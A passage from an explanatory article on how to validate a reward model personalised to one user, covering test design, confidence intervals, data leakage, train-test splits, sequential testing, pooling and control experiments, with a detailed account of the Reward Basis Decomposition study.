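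The test also needs a pass mark that allows for mistakes. If a model may disagree with Ana on one of six questions, a model with exactly her weights passes 89% of the time instead of 53%. But a model that guesses passes 11% of the time instead of 1.6%, so a test that allows mistakes needs more questions to be equally strict.

Brown and colleagues instead estimated the person's weights from all her answers and kept only the questions where the estimated difference in value was above a threshold. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, one of the tests that classified every agent correctly used only six of the 100 questions asked. In a pilot using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy reached 72% at best. Raising the threshold improved accuracy at first because fewer aligned agents failed, but raising it too far let too many misaligned agents pass. The pilot's ground truth was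 also rough, since the researchers judged each agent by whether one of its driving paths looked reasonable.

A test built this way consists of pairs selected for large differences, so the share of questions a model gets right does not estimate its accuracy on Ana's ordinary requests.

### Choosing informative pairs without biasing the score

The question about a ratio of 1.5 is an example of adaptive selection, in which earlier answers determine what to ask next. If Ana made no slips, asking about the middle of the remaining range would halve it each time. But a model that has learned from her earlier answers will be close to undecided on each new pair. If we scored it only on such pairs, it would get about half of them right, even if it was right about most of her ordinary requests. So it is best to use these pairs for fitting.

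Adaptive selection can also serve to estimate accuracy, if the tester corrects for it. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that picking the cases where a model is least certain will tend to overestimate its error, because those cases are harder than average. Their remedy is to pick cases at random with known, unequal probabilities, and to give less weight to those that were more likely to be picked. With N candidate pairs and M judgments in total, the weight of the m-th pair is

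$$v_m = (1 - c_m) + \frac{c_m}{L_m\,q_m}, \qquad c_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where L_m is the number of pairs still left before that pick, and q_m is the probability with which the tester picked that pair from among them. The estimated error rate is the average of v_m over all M pairs, counting zero for each pair the model got right. If all remaining pairs were equally likely, every weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the sample, the weight is roughly 1/(N q_m).

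Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of the 200 close pairs in a pool and 10% of the 800 clear ones, so its true error rate is 16%. If the tester makes each close pair four times as likely to be picked as a clear one, half the sample will be close pairs, and the raw error rate will be about 25%. The formula gives close pairs a weight of about 0.4 and clear pairs about 1.6, which brings the estimate back to 16% on average.

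In this example, the weighted estimate is no more precise than one from a plain random sample of the same size, so the extra work gains nothing. This is always the case when cases are picked in proportion to their expected error, as Kossen and colleagues propose for accuracy, if an answer is simply right or wrong and the pool is large. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of the expected squared error instead. Close pairs would then be twice as likely to be picked, but the gain would still be small, since 60 judgments would give about the same precision as 68 random ones.

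They also mix in some uniform sampling, so that every case has a chance of being picked. A tester who took only the 60 least certain pairs would learn nothing about the others, and no weighting could fix that. Mixing in 20% uniform sampling also keeps any weight from going much above 5, so one mistake by Ana can't dominate the result. Their method can also subtract an easily computed prediction of each error, such as one based on an AI's guess at the person's answer. The estimate stays unbiased if the size of this correction is fixed in advance, and becomes more precise if the predictions are good. They tested the method on tabular data and images, not on anyone's preferences.

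The developer can reduce Ana's judging even more when the claim compares two models, as hers does, because only the pairs on which the models disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose both models score 240 random pairs from Ana's requests and disagree on 60. If Ana judges only those 60, the developer learns the difference in accuracy as precisely as if she had judged all 240. If the personal model is right on 36 and the general model on 24, the personal model leads by 12 pairs out of 240, or five percentage points. The developer would have to state the claim as a difference in accuracy beforehand, and wouldn't learn how accurate either model is on its own.

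### Testing the replies that the personal model ranks highest

So far the test pairs have consisted of ordinary replies. But a developer usually fits a personal model to choose among several replies or to train the assistant. Ana will then see mostly replies with high scores, and a reply can score high because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose the model's score for a reply is Ana's true opinion plus an error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. This model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If it picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies, that reply will score well above average, but on average half of that lead will be error.

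Best-of-N sampling means choosing the highest-scoring of N replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger N makes a strong reply more likely to turn up, but may also make it easier to find replies that exploit the model's errors. Performance therefore often rises with N at first and then falls, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes as a common pattern. For example, Ana's 200 fitting pairs might have taught the model that she likes short letters, without including any letters that were too short. The highest-scoring of 64 replies might then be a two-line letter that leaves out the invoice number.

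Small sets of judgments probably make this worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much optimisation can improve replies when the preference data consist of M comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of replies, and p is the chance that a reply would suit the request. K measures how far the optimised replies may depart from the assistant's usual ones, and is about 1.8 when choosing the best of 16 replies. Past a certain point, more optimisation can't help without more data, and more data helps slowly. When p is 1, going from 200 comparisons to 20,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about a third.

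In the experiments, a large reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons in place of human judges. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most cases. The experiments did not test the law with human preferences. A personal model also draws on what its underlying model learned from other people, so 200 judgments are more useful than the formula suggests. But it can learn what is peculiar to Ana only from her own answers.

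A best-of-N check for Ana could run as follows:

1. Draw 30 new requests from her log.
2. Have the assistant write 16 replies to each.
3. Record which reply the personal model scores highest, which reply the general model scores highest, and one of the others at random.
4. Show Ana the personal model's winner beside the random reply and, on another occasion, beside the general model's winner. Put them on random sides and hide the scores and the source of each reply.
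5. Count her choices, leaving out comparisons in which both models picked the same reply.

Comparing the personal model's winner with a random reply shows whether choosing by that model's scores helps, and comparing it with the general model's winner shows whether personalisation adds anything. In the simple case above, the personal model's winner should beat a random reply roughly five times in six, ignoring Ana's slips. If she prefers it only about half the time, the model's errors are much worse among the replies it scores highest than among ordinary replies.

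The number of replies to choose among should be at least as large as in the intended use. If time allows, the developer can repeat the check with 4 and 64 replies to look for where adding more stops helping. Training the assistant on the scores can optimize for them more strongly than choosing among 16 replies does, so the trained assistant's replies need a separate check.

Ordinary accuracy can't replace this check. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on a benchmark the researchers had built, and again by the quality of the models' best-of-16 choices. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.26). An AI judge scored the choices in that study, whereas Ana judges the choices in her check herself.

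Winners that Ana rejects are useful for refitting because they show where the model's scores are too high. But the refitted model will have different errors and different winners, so she has to judge a new set before anyone can say the problem is gone.

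## Splitting a small set of judgments and stating the uncertainty

Ana, the invented user, has made 260 judgments, more than most people in current datasets. Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 participants from PRISM, who each had between 8 and 32 held-out pairs, with a median of 15. They also used Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments by 15,000 people in five countries. They sampled 200 people with at least 50 usable pairs each from its English-language data. Even these heavy users had a median of only 225 pairs, and a fifth of the data, about 45 pairs per person, was used for the final test.

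The 15,754 held-out pairs from PRISM are enough to measure a model's average accuracy to within about one percentage point, but its accuracy for any one participant is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

### An interval for one person's score

Suppose a model correctly predicts 12 of a typical PRISM user's 15 held-out choices, or 80%. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, giving a range from 60% to just over 100%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the model had predicted all 15 correctly, the interval would have zero width, because this method computes the standard error from the observed score.

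Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It computes the standard error from each possible true accuracy p and keeps every p that is compatible with the observed score p̂:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

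For 12 correct out of 15, the interval runs from about 55% to 93%, so the model could be barely useful or nearly perfect for this person. If Ana's personal model gets 45 of her 60 held-out pairs right, it scores 75%, with an interval from about 63% to 84%. This excludes the 50% expected from guessing but still leaves the model's accuracy quite uncertain.

Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent, and they often aren't. PRISM participants saw up to four replies at the start of a conversation, and picking one of four creates three pairs that share the chosen reply. A model that underrates that reply may get all three wrong at once. If each conversation contributes m pairs, and being right on one pair of a conversation has a correlation of ρ with being right on another, then n pairs are worth only

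$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If Ana's 60 pairs came from 20 conversations of three pairs each, and ρ was 0.2, they would be worth about 43. Her interval would then run from 60% to 86%.

### How leakage arises

Leakage means that information about the test pairs reaches the model during fitting. Suppose Ana asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, and judges four pairs of drafts in one sitting. If the model is fitted on three of the pairs, it may learn that she prefers drafts that mention the boiler's age. It will then probably get the fourth pair right without having learned anything about her taste in letters.

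A random split will almost certainly put pairs from the same conversation in both the fitting and test sets. If Ana's 260 pairs came from 65 conversations of four pairs each, and her developer drew 60 pairs at random for testing, about 99% of the test pairs would share a conversation with at least one fitting pair.

Topics and days can leak in the same way. Ana may write to the landlord again a week later, or be in a hurry one afternoon and pick the shorter reply every time. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) lists autocorrelation, the correlation of a measurement with the same measurement at another time, among the common difficulties of studying one person. Because of it, judgments made close together in time carry less new information than those made far apart.

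Leakage also distorts comparisons between models. Eldagla and colleagues built a synthetic control dataset in which each simulated user judged many pairs of replies to the same prompts. Splitting it by pair would have put the same replies in both the training and test sets, so a fitted model could have memorised which replies win, while an unfitted baseline would have gained nothing. They therefore held out whole prompts. Without that precaution, Ana's developer could easily mistake the personal model's memory of the boiler letter for successful personalisation.

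Ana judged 50 pairs twice, and both judgments of each pair have to stay on the same side of the split.

Some leaks remain however the data is split. Eldagla and colleagues found one in the published code for LoRe, the earlier personalisation method they tested. The code stored the chosen reply as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected reply reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. The model learned to detect the brackets, which also appeared in the held-out pairs. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% once the researchers fixed the formatting. To prevent this, a developer can store the replies as A and B in random order, process both with the same code, and keep the person's choice in a separate column. Very high scores are also a reason to check for leaks. Ana's accuracy ceiling is somewhere around 82% to 90%, so a score of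 98% on her choices would more likely come from a leak than from a good model of her judgment.

### Three ways to split

| Split | How to make it | What the score estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw 60 of the 260 pairs | Accuracy on further choices in conversations the model has partly seen | Overstates accuracy on new requests |
| By conversation | Draw whole conversations until about 60 pairs are out | Accuracy on new requests from the same ten weeks | The model has learned from judgments made after the test pairs as well as before |
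| Forward in time | Fit on the first 200 pairs and test on the last 60 | Accuracy on her next requests | The test covers little more than two weeks, which may be unusual ones |

Ana's developer used a forward split, which is right for a model she will use in the coming weeks. A conversation that crosses the boundary should go entirely to one side. Splitting by conversation would work just as well if her preferences and requests never changed. Daza lists a similar condition for drawing conclusions from one person's past, that the relations between the outcome and its predictors stay stable over time.

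Personal models seem particularly sensitive to the choice of split. *Group-Personalized Regression Models for Predicting Mental Health Scores* used data from people's phones to estimate their mental health scores. A fully personal model did best when it was trained on samples from all the data a person had supplied, which probably covered the full range of her scores. When it was trained only on a limited calibration set, it generalised poorly and did slightly worse than a model that drew on data from similar people.

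Forecasting further ahead is even harder. *Back to the Basics* (Engels, 2026) compared machine learning forecasts on mental health data and found that simple baselines beat sophisticated models over longer horizons. It would be wise to compare Ana's personal model on the forward split with a rule as crude as "she picks the shorter reply".

If two kinds of split each have 60 test pairs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about eight points, so only a gap of about 16 points or more would be convincing evidence of drift.

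### Cross-validation within one person

If the developer holds out 60 pairs, the model never learns from them. Cross-validation uses every pair for both training and testing. The developer divides the 260 pairs into five parts, or folds, keeping pairs from the same conversation together. The developer then fits a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing.

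A complication arises when the developer also has to choose a setting, such as how strongly to penalise departures from the general model. Trying ten settings and reporting the best cross-validated score would overstate accuracy, because the winner is partly lucky. Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 52 pairs.
2. Divide the other 208 pairs into four inner folds, and use these to choose the best of the ten settings.
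3. Fit a model with that setting on all 208 pairs and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat with each outer fold and add up the correct predictions.

This takes 205 fits, which require little compute for a simple model. If the models got 75% of the 260 pairs right, the Wilson interval would run from 69% to 80%, which looks much narrower than 63% to 84%.

However, that interval is too narrow, because any two of the five models share three quarters of their fitting data and so their errors are related. The score also comes from those five models, while Ana will use a sixth, fitted to all her data. Most folds also test a model on judgments older than some of those it learned from, which gives up the advantage of a forward split.

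One person's folds are also small, and results can vary a lot between them. In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, purely within-person models had the lowest error over the whole dataset. But their explained variance was unstable across folds and sometimes negative, meaning they did worse in those folds than predicting the average would have.

Ana may not be able to use the inner folds to choose a setting. When Eldagla and colleagues tuned their method, changing the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about three points, while the settings they compared differed by only about a tenth of a point. Even with data from many users, they had to start every run from the same values to avoid selecting noise. With 208 judgments from one person, the choice would be close to random. Ana would do better to choose the settings on other people's data and use hers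 only to fit her personal part.

If the developer wants more test pairs, a rolling forward test can provide them while keeping the judgments in time order. The developer fits a model on weeks one to six and tests it on week seven, then refits with week seven included and tests on week eight, and so on to week ten. At Ana's pace of 26 judgments a week, this gives 104 test pairs. The early models are fitted on less data than the final one, so the score will tend to slightly understate the final model's performance.

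### How a held-out set wears out

The 60 held-out pairs are trustworthy only until someone uses them to make decisions about the model. Suppose Ana's developer tries 20 versions of the personal model, each of which would predict 70% of her choices in the long run, and scores them all on the same 60 pairs. If the versions made unrelated errors, the best would score about 81% on average by luck. Real versions of one model share many errors, but even if their scores correlated at 0.75, the best would still score about 5.5 points too high on average.

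This can happen even to a careful developer. Developers normally look at the pairs the model got wrong, think of a fix and test again on the same pairs, and every round fits the model a little more closely to those 60 choices.

The written plan guards against flexible analysis, which can be as harmful as flexible modelling. Daza describes a trial in which a researcher tested on himself whether sleeping four hours or less raises blood sugar the next day. The first analysis, using assumptions made in advance, found a small rise (p = 0.023), but the effect was no longer discernible when the statistical model changed (p = 0.66).

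The best protection is to use the 60 held-out pairs once, after freezing the model and the analysis. All earlier comparisons should use the 200 fitting pairs, for example in a rolling forward test. If the developer looks at the held-out set early, they should report how many times they did so and what changed afterwards. They can then move the used pairs into the fitting set, and Ana can supply 60 new ones in a little over two weeks.

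### Looking at the results early

Sixty careful judgments take effort, so it would be kind to let Ana stop early if the answer is clear. But with an ordinary significance test, if the developer tests the results at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant one, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to roughly 14%.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for repeated looks at the results. A simple version keeps a running score that starts at 1. The developer multiplies the score by 1.5 each time the model predicts Ana's choice correctly and by 0.5 each time it is wrong. Each factor is the probability of that result if the model is 75% accurate, divided by its probability if the model is guessing. For a guessing model, the two factors are equally likely and average 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it will ever reach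 20 is at most one in 20, however often the developer looks. A model that is 75% accurate reaches 20 after about 25 pairs on average.

Beating a coin toss is a low bar, so a developer may want to show that the model's accuracy is above 60%. The factors then become 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 for a right answer and 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 for a wrong one, and a 75% accurate model needs a little over 60 pairs on average. With 45 right out of 60, the score is 19.9, just short of the threshold. The test is this strict because it allows the developer to look early. If the developer had promised to look only once, at the end, the same result would have passed easily, since a model with 60% accuracy would do that well only about 1% of the time.

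A sequential test should take the pairs in an order fixed beforehand, with at most one pair per conversation, because a run of related pairs can push the score up too quickly. Sequential tests also measure accuracy poorly. A model that happens to get the first eight pairs right ends the coin-toss version there, with a measured accuracy of 100%. If Ana wants to know how accurate the model is, not just whether it beats some standard, she should judge all 60 pairs. For experiments on one person, Daza refers readers to a 2023 paper by Malenica and others on inference that stays valid at any stopping time.

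### Borrowing from other people

Other users can make the estimate for Ana more precise. Partial pooling combines her own score with the average for everybody, and *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* describes it as a compromise between separate estimates for each participant and one estimate for all. Each person's result is a weighted mean of the two, closer to whichever is more precise. In a simple version,

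$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own score} + (1-w) \times \text{population mean}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where τ is the spread of true accuracy between people and s is the standard error of the person's own score.

Suppose personal models of this kind are right 68% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five points between users. Ana's score is 75% with a standard error of 5.6 points, so w is 25/(25 + 31.3), or 0.44. Her estimate becomes 0.44 × 75 + 0.56 × 68, or about 71%, and the 95% interval narrows to about 64% to 78%. For the PRISM user with 12 out of 15, w is 0.19, and the estimate drops from 80% to about 70%.

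Pooling reduces the typical error from 5.6 points to 3.7 for people drawn from such a population. With these numbers, it brings the estimate closer to the truth, on average, for people whose true accuracy is within about nine points of the mean, and moves it further away for the rest. If the spread follows a bell curve, about 93% of users are within that range.

Individual validation matters most for the remaining people. Suppose the model does no better than chance for Ana, getting 30 of her 60 pairs right. Partial pooling would raise her estimate from 50% to about 61%, with an interval from 54% to 69%. Because the model works for other people, the developer would conclude that it works modestly well for her too.

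The developer can also easily get the spread wrong. If it is estimated from users with 15 held-out pairs each, chance alone scatters their scores by about 12 points, so a true spread of five points would look like 13. Using 13 in the formula would give Ana's own score almost all the weight and put her estimate at 74%. The developer has to subtract the variance due to chance before using the formula. The other users should also resemble Ana in how they use the assistant.

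Daza notes that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration describes trials that borrow information in this way between groups of patients, and suggests that the same method could treat each patient as a group. For Ana, the raw score and its Wilson interval should still come first, because the written claim is about her. The pooled estimate can be reported after them, with the assumed mean and spread.

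### Pooled and person-specific models in psychology

Pooling can also be built into the model. Eldagla and colleagues penalise large personal deviations, which pulls each user's weights towards the shared ones. Psychologists have argued for years about whether to pool this way or fit a separate model to each person.

The argument for separate models is that a pattern across people can be reversed within a person, as in the example of the fast typists. van der Krieke, Emerencia and colleagues (2015), in *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Automated Time Series Analysis*, cite a study of chronic pain in which pleasant and unpleasant events correlated at 0.50 across people but at −0.25 on average within a person. Partial pooling doesn't fully solve this problem. *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* objects that multilevel models, the usual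 tool for partial pooling, still rely heavily on group parameters.

The argument for pooling is that one person's data are noisy. *Group Iterative Multiple Model Estimation Approaches in Clinical Science* reports that individual models are prone to spurious relations, and reviews a method that looks for both patterns shared across people and patterns specific to each person. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation* compared separate models for each person, a single pooled model, and a multilevel model on choices in cooperation games. The multilevel model predicted choices most accurately, and the separate models overfitted.

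The amount of data per person probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Using Machine Learning to Derive Just-In-Time and Personalized Predictors of Stress*, pooled models did better with short training periods, but individual models generally did better once a person had more than 50 days of valid data. Van der Krieke and colleagues set a minimum of 50 assessments, and preferably more, for their individual time-series models. Ana's 200 fitting pairs seem ample by that standard, but a choice between two replies carries much less information than a day's questionnaire.

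Several studies report that individual models clearly outperformed pooled ones, but the comparisons are not always fair. *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* found that individual models significantly predicted future mood for 79.0% of 143 people, compared with 58.7% and 65.7% for two versions of a pooled model. However, some of these people may have had as few as five assessments in the test set, and a model counted as successful if it predicted any one of several traits. In *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors*, a pooled model based on mood reports misclassified about 46% of cases, about 11 percentage points more than individual models. But the pooled model had no data from the person it was tested on, so the difference shows the value of having some of that person's data. A model that combined that data with other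 people's might have done better still.

The measure of success also affects how individual and pooled models compare. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions* found that the two kinds of model explained similar shares of the variance in adolescents, but the individual models had somewhat lower prediction error (0.47 to 0.76, compared with 0.52 to 0.88 for the pooled models).

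Daza cites *Must We Always Go Idiographic?* (Kaiser, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) in connection with the ergodicity information index, which measures how much information researchers lose by using one between-person structure to represent everyone. A small loss would favour a pooled model and a large loss would favour separate models, so the better choice can differ between datasets.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and that a model which also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6%. For one simulated user, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, the separate model worked, the model that also learned from others only partly worked, and a single model trained on everyone's pooled data failed. For new users with 30 to 300 pairs, a method that had learned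 from earlier users how to adapt came close to separate models trained on the full data.

Eldagla and colleagues found no such gain with real people. They fitted personal deviations for 60 new Community Alignment users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs each, and the results were never more accurate than the shared part of the model alone. With five pairs, accuracy was 1.2 points lower. The two studies differed in both methods and users. Two of the three datasets that Dong and colleagues used were synthetic, with simulated users who never contradict themselves, and each dataset had tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons from no more than eight users.

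With 200 fitting pairs, Ana's developer should probably start from a general model and fit a restrained adjustment for Ana. The 60 test pairs should still come from Ana alone, because starting from a general model makes it more likely that the fitted model misses whatever is unusual about her.

### How many held-out pairs are enough

The table gives the Wilson interval for a model that gets 75% of its test pairs right, assuming the pairs are independent. Sizes 8 and 32 match the PRISM users with the fewest and the most held-out pairs, 16 is close to the PRISM median, and 44 is close to the number held out for a typical heavy user of Community Alignment. Beyond a few dozen pairs, halving the interval's width takes about four times as many.

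| Held-out pairs | Correct | 95% interval | Width in points | Time to collect at Ana's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 41% to 93% | 52 | 2 days |
| 16 | 12 | 51% to 90% | 39 | 4 days |
| 32 | 24 | 58% to 87% | 29 | 9 days |
| 44 | 33 | 61% to 85% | 25 | 12 days |
| 60 | 45 | 63% to 84% | 21 | 16 days |
| 100 | 75 | 66% to 82% | 17 | 4 weeks |
| 200 | 150 | 69% to 80% | 12 | 8 weeks |
| 400 | 300 | 71% to 79% | 8 | 15 weeks |
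| 1,000 | 750 | 72% to 78% | 5 | 38 weeks |

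## Checking that the model fits this person and not people in general

The personal model of Ana, the invented user, predicts 45 of her 60 held-out choices (75%). It could do this without having learned anything about her, because a model of what people generally like will also predict many of her choices. For example, almost everyone prefers a reply that answers the question to one that misses the point. When Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on 60 new Community Alignment users, the part of the model shared across users predicted 66.6% of their choices on its own.

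To show that a model fits Ana in particular, a developer has to compare it with models that contain no information about her. The developer also has to check that the fitting method finds personal preferences when they exist and finds none when they don't.

### Three rivals for the personal model

The simplest baseline for the personal model is a rule based only on length, which reward models pick up easily. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with reply length, and noticeably with tone and sycophancy. Ana's developer can check in the 200 fitting pairs whether Ana tends to pick the longer or the shorter reply, then predict the same choice for the 60 held-out pairs. If this rule predicts 44 correctly and the personal model predicts 45, the model has learned little except length.

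The word-count rule has to be fitted to Ana because people may want opposite things. On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, such a rule matched users' choices only 50.8% of the time. Perhaps none of those users cared about length, or perhaps half wanted long replies and half short ones. If Ana prefers short letters, a personal model that learns this isn't wrong, but the developer could have got the same result with a one-line word-count rule.

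Two general models are worth comparing with Ana's personal model next: the best one available, and her own model with the personal part set to zero.

Personalisation passes this kind of test easily in some fields. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) compared a recommender that ranked products separately for each user with a single ranking for everyone. For beauty products, the personal rankings had the right item in the top ten for 6.95% of users, while the shared ranking did so for 1.30%. For sports goods, the figures were 3.81% and 1.93%. But people may differ much more in what they buy than in which of two replies they prefer.

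The third model to compare against is a personal model fitted to another user. If it predicts Ana's choices as well as her own model does, hers has learned nothing specific to her. This comparison can catch problems that a comparison with a general model misses. For example, Ana's model might beat the general one only because the developer fitted it to replies from the current assistant, while the general model learned from older replies. Another user's model, also fitted to the current assistant's replies, would have the same advantage.

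Comparing Ana's model with one other user's is not enough, because that person might share Ana's tastes. Ana's model should predict her held-out choices better than 19 other users' models, each fitted to 200 judgments. If the models contained no information about whose judgments they came from, hers would come first only one time in 20. The developer still needs to compare hers with the general model, because other people's models may do badly on Ana's choices due to those people's quirks, even if the general model does as well as her own.

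### Two checks on the fitting method

To check for leaks and overfitting, the developer can shuffle the labels by tossing a coin for each fitting pair and, on heads, swapping the chosen and rejected replies. A model fitted to these labels has nothing real to learn. When Eldagla and colleagues did this to all their data, accuracy on held-out pairs was 50.6% for PRISM and 49.8% for Community Alignment.

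If Ana's model starts from a general model and the developer shuffles only her labels, the general part still works, so the expected score may be higher than 50%. The score should fall to about the general model's level, or a little below. The result of a single shuffle tested on 60 pairs is very noisy, so it is better to repeat the shuffle and fit a few hundred times. If the model fitted to her real labels beats all but a few percent of the shuffled versions, her judgments contain something that the general model lacks.

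The label shuffle has to come before any other processing. LoRe's published code, for example, had a bug that left brackets around every rejected reply. If someone had shuffled the labels first, the code would have put brackets around whichever reply was now labeled rejected, and accuracy would have stayed near 98%, which is impossible without a leak. Shuffling after that step would have given 50% and hidden the leak.

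The last control, a planted preference, guards against concluding that Ana has no distinctive tastes when the method is too weak to find them. The developer invents a preference, such as one for replies that end with a question. When only one reply in a pair has this feature, the developer changes Ana's recorded answers to favor that reply, say, 70% of the time. The refitted model should then predict the changed answers on held-out pairs better than the general model does. The planted preference should be no stronger than the real ones the developer hopes to find, because even a poor method will find a preference that decides every choice.

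### Is Ana's lead of six pairs luck?

The general model gets 39 of Ana's 60 held-out pairs right, or 65%, which is ten percentage points lower than the personal model. The table shows how the two sets of predictions overlap.

| | General model right | General model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal model right** | 33 | 12 |
| **Personal model wrong** | 6 | 9 |

The 42 pairs on which both models were right or both were wrong can't tell us which is better. On the other 18, the personal model won 12 to 6. If the models were equally good, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, so the question is how often 18 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 in either direction:

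$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{18}{12} + \binom{18}{13} + \dots + \binom{18}{18}}{2^{18}} = 2 \times \frac{31{,}180}{262{,}144} \approx 0.24$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test (1947). A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four, so Ana's result is weak evidence that her model is the better one. With 18 disagreements, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is 14 to 4 or more uneven. A rough 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 4 points in favour of the general model to 24 points in favour of the personal model.

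Under the written claim, the personal model passes because it leads by more than three pairs. But with 18 disagreements, a personal model no better than the general one would also pass about a quarter of the time. The developer should report both the pass and the p-value.

About three times as many held-out pairs would probably be enough to detect a difference of this size. With 180 pairs and the same proportions, the models would disagree on 54 and split them 36 to 18, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The split could be less favourable even if the personal model really is that much better, so the chance of getting below 0.05 is about two in three. Ana would need nearly five weeks to judge another 120 pairs. If the developer decides to continue only after seeing the first result, it would be fairer to leave out the first 60 and collect 180 new ones, which would take her seven weeks.

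### Reward Basis Decomposition

The most thorough use of these controls so far is the study by Eldagla and colleagues. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, scores reply y to prompt x for user u as

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

e(x, y) is the list of 4,096 numbers from the ready-made reward model, w̄ holds the shared weights, and δ_u is user u's personal deviation. V contains a few directions in the space of those numbers, between 1 and 20 in the tests, and each direction is a quality that people might reward or penalise. The weights can be negative, so the model can represent two users who want opposite things.

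On Community Alignment, the fitted model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the ready-made reward model. This gain came from the shared part of the model, because setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a model fitted to the user also predicted her choices no better than one fitted to another user picked at random.

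They looked for reasons the method might have missed a real effect. The penalty on personal deviations could have been too strong, but removing it made no difference. Some users might have given too few judgments, but the 141 users with at least 200 pairs showed no gain, and neither did the 37 with at least 250.

They then tried the method on 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some qualities and disliked others. All the users judged the same pool of 1,200 replies, so a model couldn't succeed just by recognising which user a reply had been meant for. A single model for all users got 52.2% of held-out pairs right, and models fitted to each user got 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own model was 40 percentage points more accurate for that user than another user's model was.

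In the final control, they planted a preference in the real PRISM data, in one direction for half of the users and in the opposite direction for the other half. With about 15 pairs per user, overall accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Users' own models reached 88%, while a single model for everyone stayed at 57%. PRISM's small amount of data per person is therefore enough to find a preference that strong.

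However, the planted preference was very strong, at half the typical overall difference between two replies. If that difference were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, the planted signal would be about 32 times the normal difference along any one of them. Half of the users also shared each preference, so the method could learn the direction from everyone and only had to work out which side each person was on. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would find a weak preference that only one person has.

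The study also corrects *LoRe* (2025), which reported that its personalisation method consistently predicted preferences better than its baselines. Eldagla and colleagues found that, besides the stray brackets, the published code took its reference direction from an internal layer of the reward model instead of the part that produces the score. With both errors fixed, LoRe only matched the ready-made reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the bracket bug had affected their published figures. Comparing each user's model with other users' models would probably have revealed this bug, because every model had learned to detect the same brackets.

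### What the linear method could miss

Eldagla and colleagues say that their result is about what their method can recover, and that people may still have individual preferences it can't detect.

The method never changes the reward model that turns each reply into 4,096 numbers. That model was trained to judge general quality and may have discarded details that matter only to a few people. If Ana hates exclamation marks but the numbers barely reflect them, no choice of weights will capture her preference.

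The model also has to represent every user's taste as a mixture of at most 20 shared directions. It may not fit someone who cares about a quality that hardly anyone else notices, and a personal model would be most useful to unusual people like this.

A weighted sum is also poorly suited to preferences that depend on the situation. Ana might want short letters to clients but long ones to the tax office. The numbers depend on both the prompt and the reply, so the method could capture some of these preferences, but only if the reward model happens to represent the combination of recipient and length.

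Even among the simulated users, whose preferences were linear by design, the method matched only about half more closely to their own direction than to anyone else's.

More flexible methods might do better. *P-GenRM* uses a language model that infers a persona and scoring criteria for each user, and reports better results than earlier methods. Ma and colleagues found that the benefit of giving a reward model the user's profile depends on the underlying model. A good test of such systems would be to replace the user's history with another user's. If accuracy stays the same, the improvement comes from judging replies better in general.

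### Testing personalised models on the people they were made for

A model that adds nothing to the prediction of past choices might still write replies that the person prefers. Kirk and colleagues tested this with the 530 PRISM participants who returned after two years. Each compared four language models blind:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- a pooled model, which was the same model trained further on all PRISM participants' preferences
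- a personalised model, trained on the same preferences but with a block of numbers for each participant
- a prompted model, which received a description of the participant as text

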